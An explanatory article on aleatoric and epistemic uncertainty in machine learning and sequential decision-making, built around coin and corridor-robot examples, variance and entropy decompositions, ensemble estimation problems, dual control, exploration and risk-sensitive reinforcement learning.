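# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in sequential decision-making, and how unexplained variance compounds over time

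## The two kinds of uncertainty and the basic terms of sequential decisions

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is the spread in outcomes that remains for a given set of inputs even when the true probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model or parameter value is right, and more data could reduce it. The distinction matters especially in sequential decision-making, where a person or machine acts many times in a row and each action affects the situation for the next. An early error may fade or grow over the following steps, depending partly on which kind of uncertainty caused it.

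"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. An appendix to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Analysts may be unsure of the false-alarm rate and can study it, but even with a good estimate they can't be sure whether a false alarm will occur today. Philosophers also call probability epistemic when it means a degree of belief and aleatoric when it means a statistical frequency. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, reviews the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that probability has had both meanings since the modern concept emerged around 1660. Machine learning researchers began using the terms explicitly much more recently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric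 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, cite work on medical decisions from 2014 and on deep learning from 2017.

Under a working definition from structural engineering (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009, *Aleatory or epistemic?*), an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the modeller's options as well as on the world. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise describe the split as a modelling convention and not a property of the data. Researchers dispute whether any noise is irreducible in a stronger sense, but the working definition does not depend on the answer.

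### Two coins

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) use two coins in *The Neural Testbed* to show how alike the two kinds of uncertainty can look. The first coin is fair, and the bettor knows this. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and the bettor does not know which. For a single toss of either coin, the bettor has to give heads a probability of one half.

To separate the cases, write y = 1 for heads and y = 0 for tails, and let θ be the coin's probability of heads. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the outcome into two terms:

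Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The vertical bar means "given", and E is an average. To get the first term, the aleatoric part, the bettor works out how much the tosses would vary under each value of θ that is still possible, then averages the results. To get the second term, the epistemic part, the bettor works out the mean outcome under each of those values and measures how much the means differ. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies the same law to neural networks, with the network's weights in place of θ.

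A coin with a given θ has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ). The fair coin is known to have θ = 1/2, so the first term is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 and the second is 0. For the trick coin, θ is either 0 or 1, and θ(1 − θ) is 0 in both cases, so the first term is 0. Its two possible means, 0 and 1, are each 0.5 away from their average, so the second term is 0.5² = 0.25. Both coins have a total variance of 0.25, but it is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the trick coin. One toss of the trick coin reduces its variance to zero, while the fair coin's variance stays at 0.25 no matter how many times it is tossed.

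Most real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a coin about which the bettor knows nothing, so that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The forecast is again one half and the total variance 0.25, of which 1/6 (about 0.167) is aleatoric and 1/12 (about 0.083) epistemic. If 100 tosses then produce 50 heads, the bettor's beliefs about θ narrow and the epistemic term falls to about 0.002. The aleatoric term rises to about 0.248, although the coin has not changed, because this term is an average over the bettor's beliefs. It measures how much noise the bettor expects, and approaches the true amount only as the bettor learns.

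A matching split uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability on which the toss of a fair coin counts as one bit:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

Here H is the entropy, and I(y; θ) is the mutual information between the outcome y and the parameter θ, which is how much learning θ would reduce uncertainty about y on average. The two measures have the following values for the three coins.

| The bettor's belief | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric entropy (bits) | Epistemic entropy (bits) |
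|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The measures do not always agree so well. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds the entropy version because variance summarises a distribution by its second moments alone. For example, there may be two equally likely hypotheses about where a sliding object will stop. Under the first, it stops exactly on a mark. Under the second, it stops one centimetre to the left or right of the mark, with equal probability. Both hypotheses have the same mean, so the epistemic variance is zero, but the mutual information is one bit because a single observation would show which hypothesis is true. Variance is still easier to use for long tasks, because the variance of a sum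 of many steps follows directly from the variances of the steps and the covariances between them.

Some researchers would also measure the trick coin's epistemic uncertainty differently. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) discuss this same belief, with θ either 0 or 1, in *Position*. On the mutual-information view, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two remaining models disagree completely. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, which puts it close to zero. The disagreement between the models seems more relevant to a person about to bet on the next toss.

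Both kinds of uncertainty are different from error. A bettor who is convinced that the trick coin has two heads, when it has two tails, has no epistemic uncertainty but will lose every bet on heads. The gap between what a learner has learned and the truth is the learner's epistemic error, and it exists whether or not the learner is aware of it.

### A robot in a corridor

Researchers mostly use the Markov decision process to describe tasks in which actions affect what happens. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) sets out its standard form. As an example of such a task, suppose a robot has to walk along a corridor in twenty steps without touching the walls, and some patches of the floor are slippery.

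The robot's state describes its situation at a given step, here its distance along the corridor and its distance from the centre line. An action is what it does in that state, such as steering ten degrees to the left. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A simple example is "steer back towards the centre line whenever you are off it". The transition is the move to the next state. On dry floor the robot ends up almost exactly where it aimed, but on a slippery patch it may also slide sideways, so describing a transition generally requires a probability for each possible next state. After each step the robot receives a reward, for example one point if it is clear of the walls and none if it is not. The number of steps is the horizon, written T, and the total reward over the horizon is the return. With T = 20, a robot that is clear of the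 walls after every step has a return of 20.

A robot in state s_t chooses action a_t with probability π(a_t | s_t), receives reward r_t, and moves to state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Its return is r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

Each coin corresponds to a patch on the corridor floor. One patch may be worn so that the robot slides unpredictably on half of its crossings, and its engineers know this. Another patch may have a fresh coat of wax, in which case the robot will always slide, or no wax, in which case it never will, and the engineers have not found out which. The risk on a first crossing is the same for both patches, but they behave very differently over repeated crossings.

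The corridor also differs from the coin toss in that it is a closed loop, meaning that a policy's actions change the states it meets next. A robot that steers badly at step six starts step seven from a different place, perhaps nearer the wall or on a patch it would otherwise have missed. A weather forecaster who is wrong on Monday, by contrast, does not change the weather on Tuesday. In a closed loop, a policy's accuracy partly determines which situations it must handle later.

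One of the simplest ways to obtain a policy is behaviour cloning, which means learning a policy by predicting an expert's recorded actions, without further interaction. For example, a human operator steers the robot down the corridor forty times while a computer records each state and the operator's action in it. A training program then adjusts a model to match the recorded actions as closely as possible, for instance by reducing the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This average is the training loss. Training has converged when further training no longer lowers the loss.

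A policy can still be wrong after training has converged. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the predictor a learner finds from the best one its type of model allows, and that one from the best predictor of any type. They call uncertainty about the first gap approximation uncertainty, which arises here because forty walks may be too few to find the best predictor of its type. They call uncertainty about the second gap model uncertainty, which arises because the type of model may be wrong, as when the operator weaves between patches but the model can only represent steering in proportion to the distance from the centre line. They count both as epistemic, and training for longer on the same forty walks removes neither.

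Even a much larger record may not help if it comes from the wrong places. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. All the training data come from one input, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second input, the label equals a hidden bit, and the flips carry no information about that bit. More data from the first input never reduces the uncertainty about the second, but one observation at the second removes it entirely. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. The operator's record has the same limitation if she always kept to the centre of the corridor and the floor near the walls is different. States that the training data cover thinly or not at all are out of distribution, and for them the common phrase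 "reducible with more data" is true only of data gathered there.

### What a model leaves unexplained

Engineers see a model's predictions, the outcomes, and the differences between them, so they can rarely observe noise and ignorance separately. Unexplained variance is the part of the variance in outcomes that a model's inputs do not account for. It can combine true noise, the effects of missing inputs, and the model's own error.

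Suppose a model predicts how far the robot will slide on a certain patch, using only the robot's position. On half of the days, a cleaner has mopped the floor. The robot's slides average 6 centimetres on those days and 0 on the others, and individual slides vary around each average with a variance of 1 cm². The best prediction from position alone is 3 centimetres. Each daily average is 3 centimetres from that prediction, so the variance around it is 1 + 3² = 10 cm². If the model instead predicts 5 centimetres, its prediction is 2 centimetres from the best one, and its average squared error is 10 + 2² = 14 cm².

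Of those 14 cm², 4 are the model's own error, 9 come from an input that nobody recorded, and 1 is noise that remains once the state of the floor is known. A longer record of the same kind would allow the model to correct its prediction to 3 centimetres, which would reduce the total to 10 cm² but no lower. For a model whose only input is position, all 10 cm² are therefore aleatoric under the definition in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which refers to randomness "unaccounted for by the observed variables". For an engineer who can fit a moisture sensor, 9 of the 10 are epistemic under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, because she knows how to remove them. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that additional inputs reduce aleatoric uncertainty but tend to increase epistemic uncertainty, since the richer model is harder to fit. With the sensor, the model has to learn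 two averages, one for wet days and one for dry, from the same number of crossings.

The model's own error can also have two sources. If the engineers retrained the model from scratch on many separate records, its predictions would vary with the record used, and their average might still be wrong. The variation is called variance, and the gap between the average and the right answer is called bias. The standard decomposition of squared error adds the variance and the squared bias to the noise. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) matches the noise term to aleatoric uncertainty and the variance term to epistemic uncertainty. Bias is harder to classify, because a model of the wrong type stays biased however many records it learns from.

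A large unexplained variance is thus equally weak evidence of a noisy world and of a bad model. Its implications for a policy depend on how noise and error affect one another over time. If the operator's hand is unsteady, her recorded actions scatter around the ones she intended. Does this noise make the cloned policy less accurate, or does it only make the policy's predictions look worse against her record? If the policy does become less accurate, does the damage outlast training, or would a longer record repair it? Once the robot walks the corridor by itself, under what conditions does the variance of its position grow with every step, and when does it level off?

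## Whether noise is ever irreducible, and whether the two kinds can be measured apart

In the corridor example, a moisture sensor would explain 9 of the 10 cm² of variance that a model using only position treats as noise. Better instruments might explain the remaining 1 cm² too, in which case "irreducible" noise is only variation that nobody has measured yet.

*Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual examples of aleatoric uncertainty (coin flips, dice, thermal noise in sensors, turbulent air) are reducible in principle, because they all follow deterministic laws in classical mechanics. A Laplacian demon, an imagined being that knows the exact state of the world and can calculate without limit, would predict every one of them. The only remaining candidate for true randomness is quantum measurement, and whether it qualifies depends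 on the interpretation. In the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement outcomes are random. In Bohmian mechanics, particles have definite positions that nobody knows, so the uncertainty is epistemic. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, and observers are unsure only which branch they are in.

The author does not want engineers to drop the term. Trying to eliminate the thermal noise in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, by learning would be absurd, and a variance parameter represents that noise well. The author objects to treating the parameter as a discovery about the universe when it only reflects the level of description the modeller chose.

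Readers replied that the demon's task is harder than the post suggests, because chaotic systems magnify tiny differences very quickly. One reader estimated that a forecast of the motions of a gas's atoms would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if the measured gravity were wrong by only the effect of moving one electron by the Planck length (far smaller than an atomic nucleus) at the edge of the visible universe. An air molecule collides about six billion times a second, so the forecast would last less than a hundred-millionth of a second. Another reader noted that chaos also amplifies quantum randomness to visible scales, possibly even enough to affect a coin toss.

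These replies leave the metaphysical question open, since a demon outside physics could still calculate the outcome. But any real predictor is made of matter and has limited instruments, so some spread in outcomes will remain for it. *It's all in your head* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from probability theory. On its account, which follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a probability always expresses someone's degree of belief, even when chance causes the uncertainty. By de Finetti's representation theorem, a person who thinks the order of an endless series of tosses carries no information must bet as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads. The θ in the coin examples is therefore usable whether or not objective chances exist.

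### What another input does

A more modest position between these is that noise is irreducible relative to a set of inputs. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) places the boundary between reducible and irreducible noise where the modeller stops refining the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise by tracking more of the hidden quantities.

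The law of total variance makes this exact. Let x stand for the inputs a model already has and z for one that it might gain:

E[Var(y | x)] = E[Var(y | x, z)] + E[Var(E[y | x, z] | x)]

The left side is the average noise without z. The right side is the noise that remains with z plus the variance that z explains. Neither term can be negative, so an extra input never raises the noise on average. In the corridor, the equation is 10 = 1 + 9.

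Adding information can still raise the noise in a particular case. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000-square-foot flat on sale for 10 million dollars. From the size and price alone, a model can put the probability of a sale close to zero. If the data also show that the flat is a penthouse on Park Avenue, that probability may move close to one half, where the outcome is most uncertain.

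Extra inputs also change epistemic uncertainty, by an amount that can be calculated in a small regression. Suppose the robot crosses one patch of floor once a day for 200 working days, and the floor is wet on a random half of them, regardless of the weekday. The model learns an average slide for each combination of inputs. Its epistemic variance is the variance of such an average from one 200-day record to another, which equals the noise variance divided by the number of crossings in the average.

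| Inputs besides position | Averages to learn | Crossings per average (about) | Aleatoric variance (cm²) | Epistemic variance (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Weekday | 5 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Wet or dry floor | 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Wet or dry floor, and weekday | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

The weekday doesn't explain any of the variation, so splitting the record by weekday leaves the noise variance unchanged and multiplies the epistemic variance by five. Splitting it by the state of the floor reduces both variances, even though it doubles the number of averages to estimate. In general, splitting the record into k equal groups lowers the epistemic variance only if it cuts the noise variance by more than a factor of k.

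The common statement that more inputs mean more epistemic uncertainty holds only if the inputs are not too useful. Heiss and colleagues expect more observations or better prior assumptions to reduce epistemic uncertainty but not noise, and they expect less noise to reduce epistemic uncertainty too. They expect more inputs to reduce noise on average and "typically" increase epistemic uncertainty, especially if the inputs are not very useful. The moisture sensor is an exception because it removes most of the noise that was making the averages hard to learn.

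In tasks that extend over time, it is also unclear what counts as one observation. Heiss and colleagues describe a hospital that measures each patient repeatedly. If each patient counts as one observation, more frequent measurements are additional inputs, and the uncertainty they remove was aleatoric. The same uncertainty was epistemic if each measurement counts as an observation, because the extra measurements are then additional data. The robot's record has the same ambiguity, since a walk of twenty steps could be one observation or twenty.

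### Definitions that conflict

Researchers who agree on the inputs and the unit of observation may still disagree about how to measure each kind of uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post for the 2025 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists nine positions from the literature, some of which contradict one another. For example, epistemic uncertainty can mean the number of models that still fit the data, the disagreement among those models, the distance of an input from the training data, or what remains after subtracting aleatoric from total uncertainty.

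The trick coin example showed that counting the surviving models and measuring their disagreement can give opposite answers. The ICLR post adds that a measure based on distance from the training data gives neither answer here, because it depends on how much data lay near the input. Better estimation can't resolve the conflict, since the example contains no estimation error.

Heiss and colleagues think that the dispute matters little in practice and would call the uncertainty high. They also warn against trusting a belief split between two extremes when it comes from neural networks. Many networks give probabilities close to 0 or 1 far from their training data. If several networks give conflicting probabilities near 0 and 1 there, these extremes are usually a side effect of extrapolation and not good evidence that the outcome is free of noise.

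Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. If a modeller fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the poor fit leaves some error however much data she collects. This error is aleatoric if aleatoric uncertainty is defined as the error of the best model of the chosen type. If it is defined as only the variance of the outcome at each input, the error is epistemic, and a more flexible model would remove it. Young proves a related result, that no classification can in general both equate epistemic uncertainty with mutual information and define it as the part that disappears with more training data. In Young's example of the hidden bit, all the uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, yet training data of the original kind never reduces it.

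An agent that acts over time can change whether its uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic. The ICLR post considers a chatbot that has received an ambiguous question. Given the conversation so far, the spread of possible answers is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the chatbot can reduce that spread by asking a follow-up question, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, the post suggests that the uncertainty may count as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking.

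### Starting from a decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) traces this confusion to the use of two terms for more than two quantities. It finds that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean the unpredictability that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data, the unpredictability of the process that produced the training data, the unpredictability of the test data, or the average noise the model currently expects. These can all differ. A model with the wrong assumptions may never match the process that produced its data, and the noise a model expects now may poorly predict the noise it will expect later, as with the coin of unknown bias.

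Their replacement begins with a decision and a loss function, which gives the cost of each action a for each possible truth z. Uncertainty is the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best action under her current beliefs:

h = min over a of E[loss(a, z)]

The reducible part of a decision-maker's uncertainty is the amount by which she expects h, her lowest achievable expected loss, to fall after gathering new data in a specified way. What h measures depends on the decision and the loss. If she must name a single number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If she must state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one, h is the entropy.

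For example, the robot has an even chance of sliding the first time it crosses either the worn patch of corridor floor or the possibly waxed one. Suppose that it loses 10 points for a slide and 2 for a detour. Crossing either patch for the first time has an expected loss of 5, so the detour is better and h is 2 for both. Inspecting the second patch for wax would let the robot cross without loss half the time, which lowers the expected loss to 1. Inspection can therefore remove one of the two points. Inspecting the worn patch would not lower the expected loss. If the robot lost no points for a detour, h would be zero for both patches because it could avoid the risk, even though the variance of the outcome would be as large as before.

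Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, build on this approach and derive many of the existing measures from different choices of loss. They see disagreements between measures as consequences of those choices, not contradictions. This explains the difference between variance and entropy well, but a definition must still specify which data a person could gather, as Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition does.

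The replacement has practical limits because a loss function can be hard to specify and nobody can observe what a model would believe after infinite data. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the benefit of a finite batch of data. In simple simulations where they knew the truth, they also tested mutual information, the most common epistemic measure. It was a better estimate of what the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation than of how far the model's predictive uncertainty would eventually fall. A modeller can therefore use mutual information to choose the next data point, but it may be a poor estimate of the total uncertainty that more data will remove.

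### Estimates that mix the two

Even with an agreed definition, an estimate can be wrong because the model behind it is wrong. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) examines the deep ensemble, a popular method that trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicts both an outcome and a noise variance. The average of the noise variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the spread of the predicted outcomes is the epistemic estimate.

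Suppose every network in an ensemble predicts a slide of 5 centimetres when the correct prediction is 3. The networks learn their noise variance from their squared errors, so they report 14 cm² when the true variance is 10. Because their predictions agree, the ensemble reports no epistemic uncertainty. The total still includes the 4 cm² of model error, but it is classed as noise.

Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. On one side of their test curve, the true function oscillated rapidly with almost no noise. The ensemble failed to fit the oscillations, and it estimated substantial noise but low epistemic uncertainty there. Using a more flexible model does not fully solve the problem, because networks are usually trained with regularization to keep them from fitting limited data too closely, and this can bias even a network flexible enough to represent the true function.

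Ensembles also miss part of the variance. A network's predictions depend on the randomness of training and on the particular dataset it received. Members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their spread reflects only the randomness of training. To measure the missing part, Jiménez and colleagues simulated 20 separate datasets and trained 10 networks on each. Predictions varied more across all 200 networks than within an ordinary ensemble. Training each member on a random resample of the same dataset captures some of the effect of the data, but in their experiments this still underestimated the variance. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for bias.

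The aleatoric and epistemic estimates may also contain much of the same information. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods that split uncertainty in two on ImageNet, a large image collection. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. Some correlation was inevitable because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explained a correlation of at most 0.45. They found a correlation of only 0.15 for one pair of estimates, taken from two separate methods, a detector of images unlike the training data and the unpredictability of an ordinary network's output.

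Later tests make that result look less damning. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and took their disagreement as a stand-in for the true noise. A model's avoidable error is its loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with about fifty labels each, the true noise and the avoidable error had a correlation of 0.87. The models made their largest avoidable errors on images that people found ambiguous. Accurate estimates of the two quantities would also be strongly correlated on such data, so a high correlation does not prove that a method has failed.

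However, the same tests give little reason to trust the separation. On two datasets where total and avoidable error clearly differed, Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best weighted combination of each method's two estimates. For the median method, this combination closed only 4% of the gap between the best single estimate and the ideal ordering on one dataset, and 9% on the other.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from random functions with known noise, so that they could calculate how uncertain a learner ought to be at each input. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The true aleatoric variance and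 the true spread of plausible functions were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average. For most methods, the correlation between the two estimates was between 0.33 and 0.57, although one method's two estimates ranked the inputs almost identically. On this evidence, the methods mix the two kinds of uncertainty less than the 2024 benchmark suggested. They still don't adequately capture bias, since every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than the model's expected avoidable error.

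Some designs separate the two kinds of uncertainty better when they have additional information. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate was related to prediction errors, while the aleatoric estimate was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement, but only on datasets that recorded it.

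Heiss and colleagues ran a simpler check by adding training data and seeing how the two estimates changed. The epistemic estimates of their larger ensembles fell on all six text-classification tasks. The aleatoric estimates rose on average, although more data can't change the true noise. They attribute this rise to poor initial estimates of the noise, made when epistemic uncertainty was still high.

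### What survives for someone who must act

Some decisions do not require the separation at all. Paplhám and colleagues consider a predictor that may decline to answer, and ask which inputs it should decline if it has to limit its total error, its avoidable error, or both. They prove that the best rule is to rank inputs by a weighted sum,

(1 − λ)A + λE

where A is the true aleatoric part, E is the true epistemic part, and λ is between 1/2 and 1. When only total error matters, λ is 1/2 and the rule uses the plain sum of the two. An operator who wants to keep the robot off any patch where it may slide is in this position, because a slide does the same damage whatever its cause. The larger λ is, the more the rule depends on a good estimate of E, which is the harder of the two to estimate.

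The distinction matters more when someone is deciding whether to gather data, but even a perfect epistemic estimate can mislead them. Paplhám and colleagues tested a method that chose new images to label by where a model's true avoidable error was largest. This generally worked less well than choosing the images on which its predictions were most uncertain. A new label is useful to the extent that it improves the retrained model on all images, and correcting a large error on one unusual image may do little for the others.

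Engineers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the reduction directly. They can retrain the robot's model on a longer record, or fit a moisture sensor for a trial period, and compare the errors on new crossings. The results depend on the inputs, the source of the data and the chosen loss, but not on whether the floor is truly random. Testing on new crossings also reveals bias that would appear as noise in an ensemble's estimate. For this reason, Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that checking it against outside data is essential.

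## Where each kind enters a policy, and what response it calls for

An operator who just wants to keep the robot off slippery patches needs to know only the total uncertainty. If the robot has to get down the corridor, it can take a detour, cross more slowly or test the floor, and the best choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

### One decision cycle

At each step the robot reads its sensors, chooses an action, moves and receives a reward. Noise can enter at any of these four points. While the robot is still learning, it also updates its model of the floor, its policy or both. Epistemic uncertainty enters through whatever the robot has learned from limited data.

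| Entry point | Kind | Example in the corridor | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noise | The range sensor reads 12 cm when the wall is 10 cm away | Average several readings |
| Choice of action | Noise | The policy steers left or right at random | Make the policy less random |
| Transition | Noise | The robot slides on a worn patch | Keep further from the wall |
| Reward | Noise | The contact sensor misses some touches | Average over more walks |
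| Learned dynamics | Epistemic | The record contains no crossing of a certain patch | Make a test crossing |
| Value estimates | Epistemic | The robot has rarely tried the route along the left wall | Try the route, if that is safe |
| Policy parameters | Epistemic | The operator never walked the robot near the walls | Ask her for more demonstrations |

Noise in observations and noise in transitions both make a robot's next reading hard to predict, but they need different treatment. Observation noise can produce a wrong reading, which does harm only if the policy acts on it. Transition noise, such as the robot sliding, changes the robot's actual position, and better sensors don't prevent that.

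The randomness of the policy itself is unusual because the designer controls it. The law of total variance separates it from the randomness of the floor. With s for the current state, a for the action and s′ for the next state,

Var(s′ | s) = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a])

Suppose the floor adds a variance of 1 cm² to the robot's sideways position, and the policy aims 2 cm to the left or right with equal probability. The total variance is then 1 + 2² = 5 cm², and the designer could remove the 4 cm² that comes from the policy. Designers often keep some randomness because it is the simplest way to try new actions, but it is also wasteful. Lines (2019), in *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, notes that random actions often take an agent back to places it already knows and can repeatedly steer a real machine into danger.

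Epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics arises because many different functions can fit a short record of transitions. A planner that picks one makes arbitrary predictions away from the data and treats them as certain. Reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from rewards by trial and error, can also skip the dynamics and estimate the value of each action, meaning the return the agent can expect after taking it. Such methods usually train the estimate for one state towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so ignorance about later states spreads to earlier ones. The training target also moves as the estimates change. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, found that the resulting errors included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, especially late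 in training. A cloned policy may have neither a dynamics model nor value estimates, but its parameters are still uncertain, because several settings may match the operator's forty walks equally well and steer differently near the walls.

### Steering and learning with the same action

The idea that an action can both steer a system and supply information about it comes from control engineering. In a series of papers on "dual control" starting in 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum argued that the controller of a partly unknown system has to steer it and investigate it at the same time, and that these aims can conflict.

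Suppose a mechanic may have connected the robot's steering the wrong way round. The robot is 2 centimetres off the centre line. A steering command u moves it by bu, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the cost of each step is the squared distance from the centre line. The expected cost of the next step is

E[(2 + bu)²] = 4 + u²

because the two possible values of b cancel in the middle term. A controller that looks only one step ahead chooses u = 0. It therefore learns nothing about b and pays 4 at every step, or 80 over a corridor of twenty steps. If it tries u = 0.1 instead, the first step costs 4.01 on average, but the movement shows which way the steering works. The robot can return to the centre line at the second step and stay there, for a total cost of 4.01. On the last step of the corridor the same test would be pointless, because no decision remains that could use the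 result.

If the floor also shifted the robot at random by about a centimetre per step, a test of 0.1 would reveal very little, and the controller would need a larger test or many small ones. An exact solution must account for every belief the controller might later hold, which is practical only for small problems, so most learning agents use an approximation.

One popular approximation is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one of the models it still considers plausible and acts as if that model were correct. While the plausible models disagree about the best action, the agent tries different actions. Once they agree, every draw leads to the same action and exploration ends. If the agent instead drew a possible outcome from the noise, its choices would stay random however much it learned. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier,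 Senanayake and colleagues (2022) therefore expect agents that sample from epistemic uncertainty to learn from less experience than agents that sample from noise.

Epistemic uncertainty has a different role after training, when it should flag situations unlike those the agent has practised. An agent that can no longer learn gains nothing from trying an action to learn about it, so ignorance becomes a reason for caution, just as noise is. Depeweg and colleagues allow for both kinds of caution with a risk measure that has separate terms for aversion to noise and aversion to model error.

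The usual response to noise is to hedge, accepting a lower average result to avoid bad outcomes. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020), an agent can reach a goal by two paths. It loses one point per step and gains ten at the goal. The short path runs along a cliff, where the wind blows the agent off the ledge with a probability of 5%, and its expected return is 4.8. The longer, safe path always returns 4. The agent scores each action by taking its expected return, subtracting λ times the standard deviation due to noise, and adding a random amount that is larger when epistemic uncertainty is high, which makes it explore. With λ = 0.5, the agent should prefer the safe path if the noise on the cliff path has a standard deviation above 1.6, because 4.8 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 4. In the experiment, agents with this penalty learned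 to take the safe path, while an otherwise identical agent with λ = 0 kept taking the cliff path.

The agent with λ = 0 was not making a mistake, since the figure of 4.8 already includes the falls. The safe path lowers the average return by 0.8 points, so it is worth choosing only if a fall is worse than the reward reflects. Even without that preference, an agent that maximises the average return will sometimes be cautious. If touching a wall loses points, a noisy floor lowers the expected return of walking close to it, so the agent will keep its distance.

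An agent can respond to either kind of uncertainty by asking for help. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. During training, the car handed control to an expert program for several steps whenever either kind of uncertainty was high compared with recent values. In fairly dense traffic, this raised the success rate on new junctions from 67% to about 74%, although results varied by around 5 points between runs. Allowing advice for up to three quarters of training instead of half lowered success to 64%. The expert program had access to the positions of all vehicles, including those hidden from the car, so asking for help at a blind corner was reasonable even though the uncertainty there was noise to the car.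 After training, when no expert was available, the car braked to a stop if the noise estimate was unusually high, and success rose to 76%.

### Rewarding surprise

An agent that confuses noise with ignorance may explore the wrong things. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so researchers often add a "curiosity" reward equal to the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation. This leads the agent to unfamiliar places, where its errors are large. But noise causes errors too, and learning does not remove those. On the slippery patch where the model's average squared error was 14 cm², learning can lower it only to 10 cm². On dry floor the error falls almost to zero. A robot with a curiosity reward would therefore keep returning to the slippery patch long after it had learned everything it could there.

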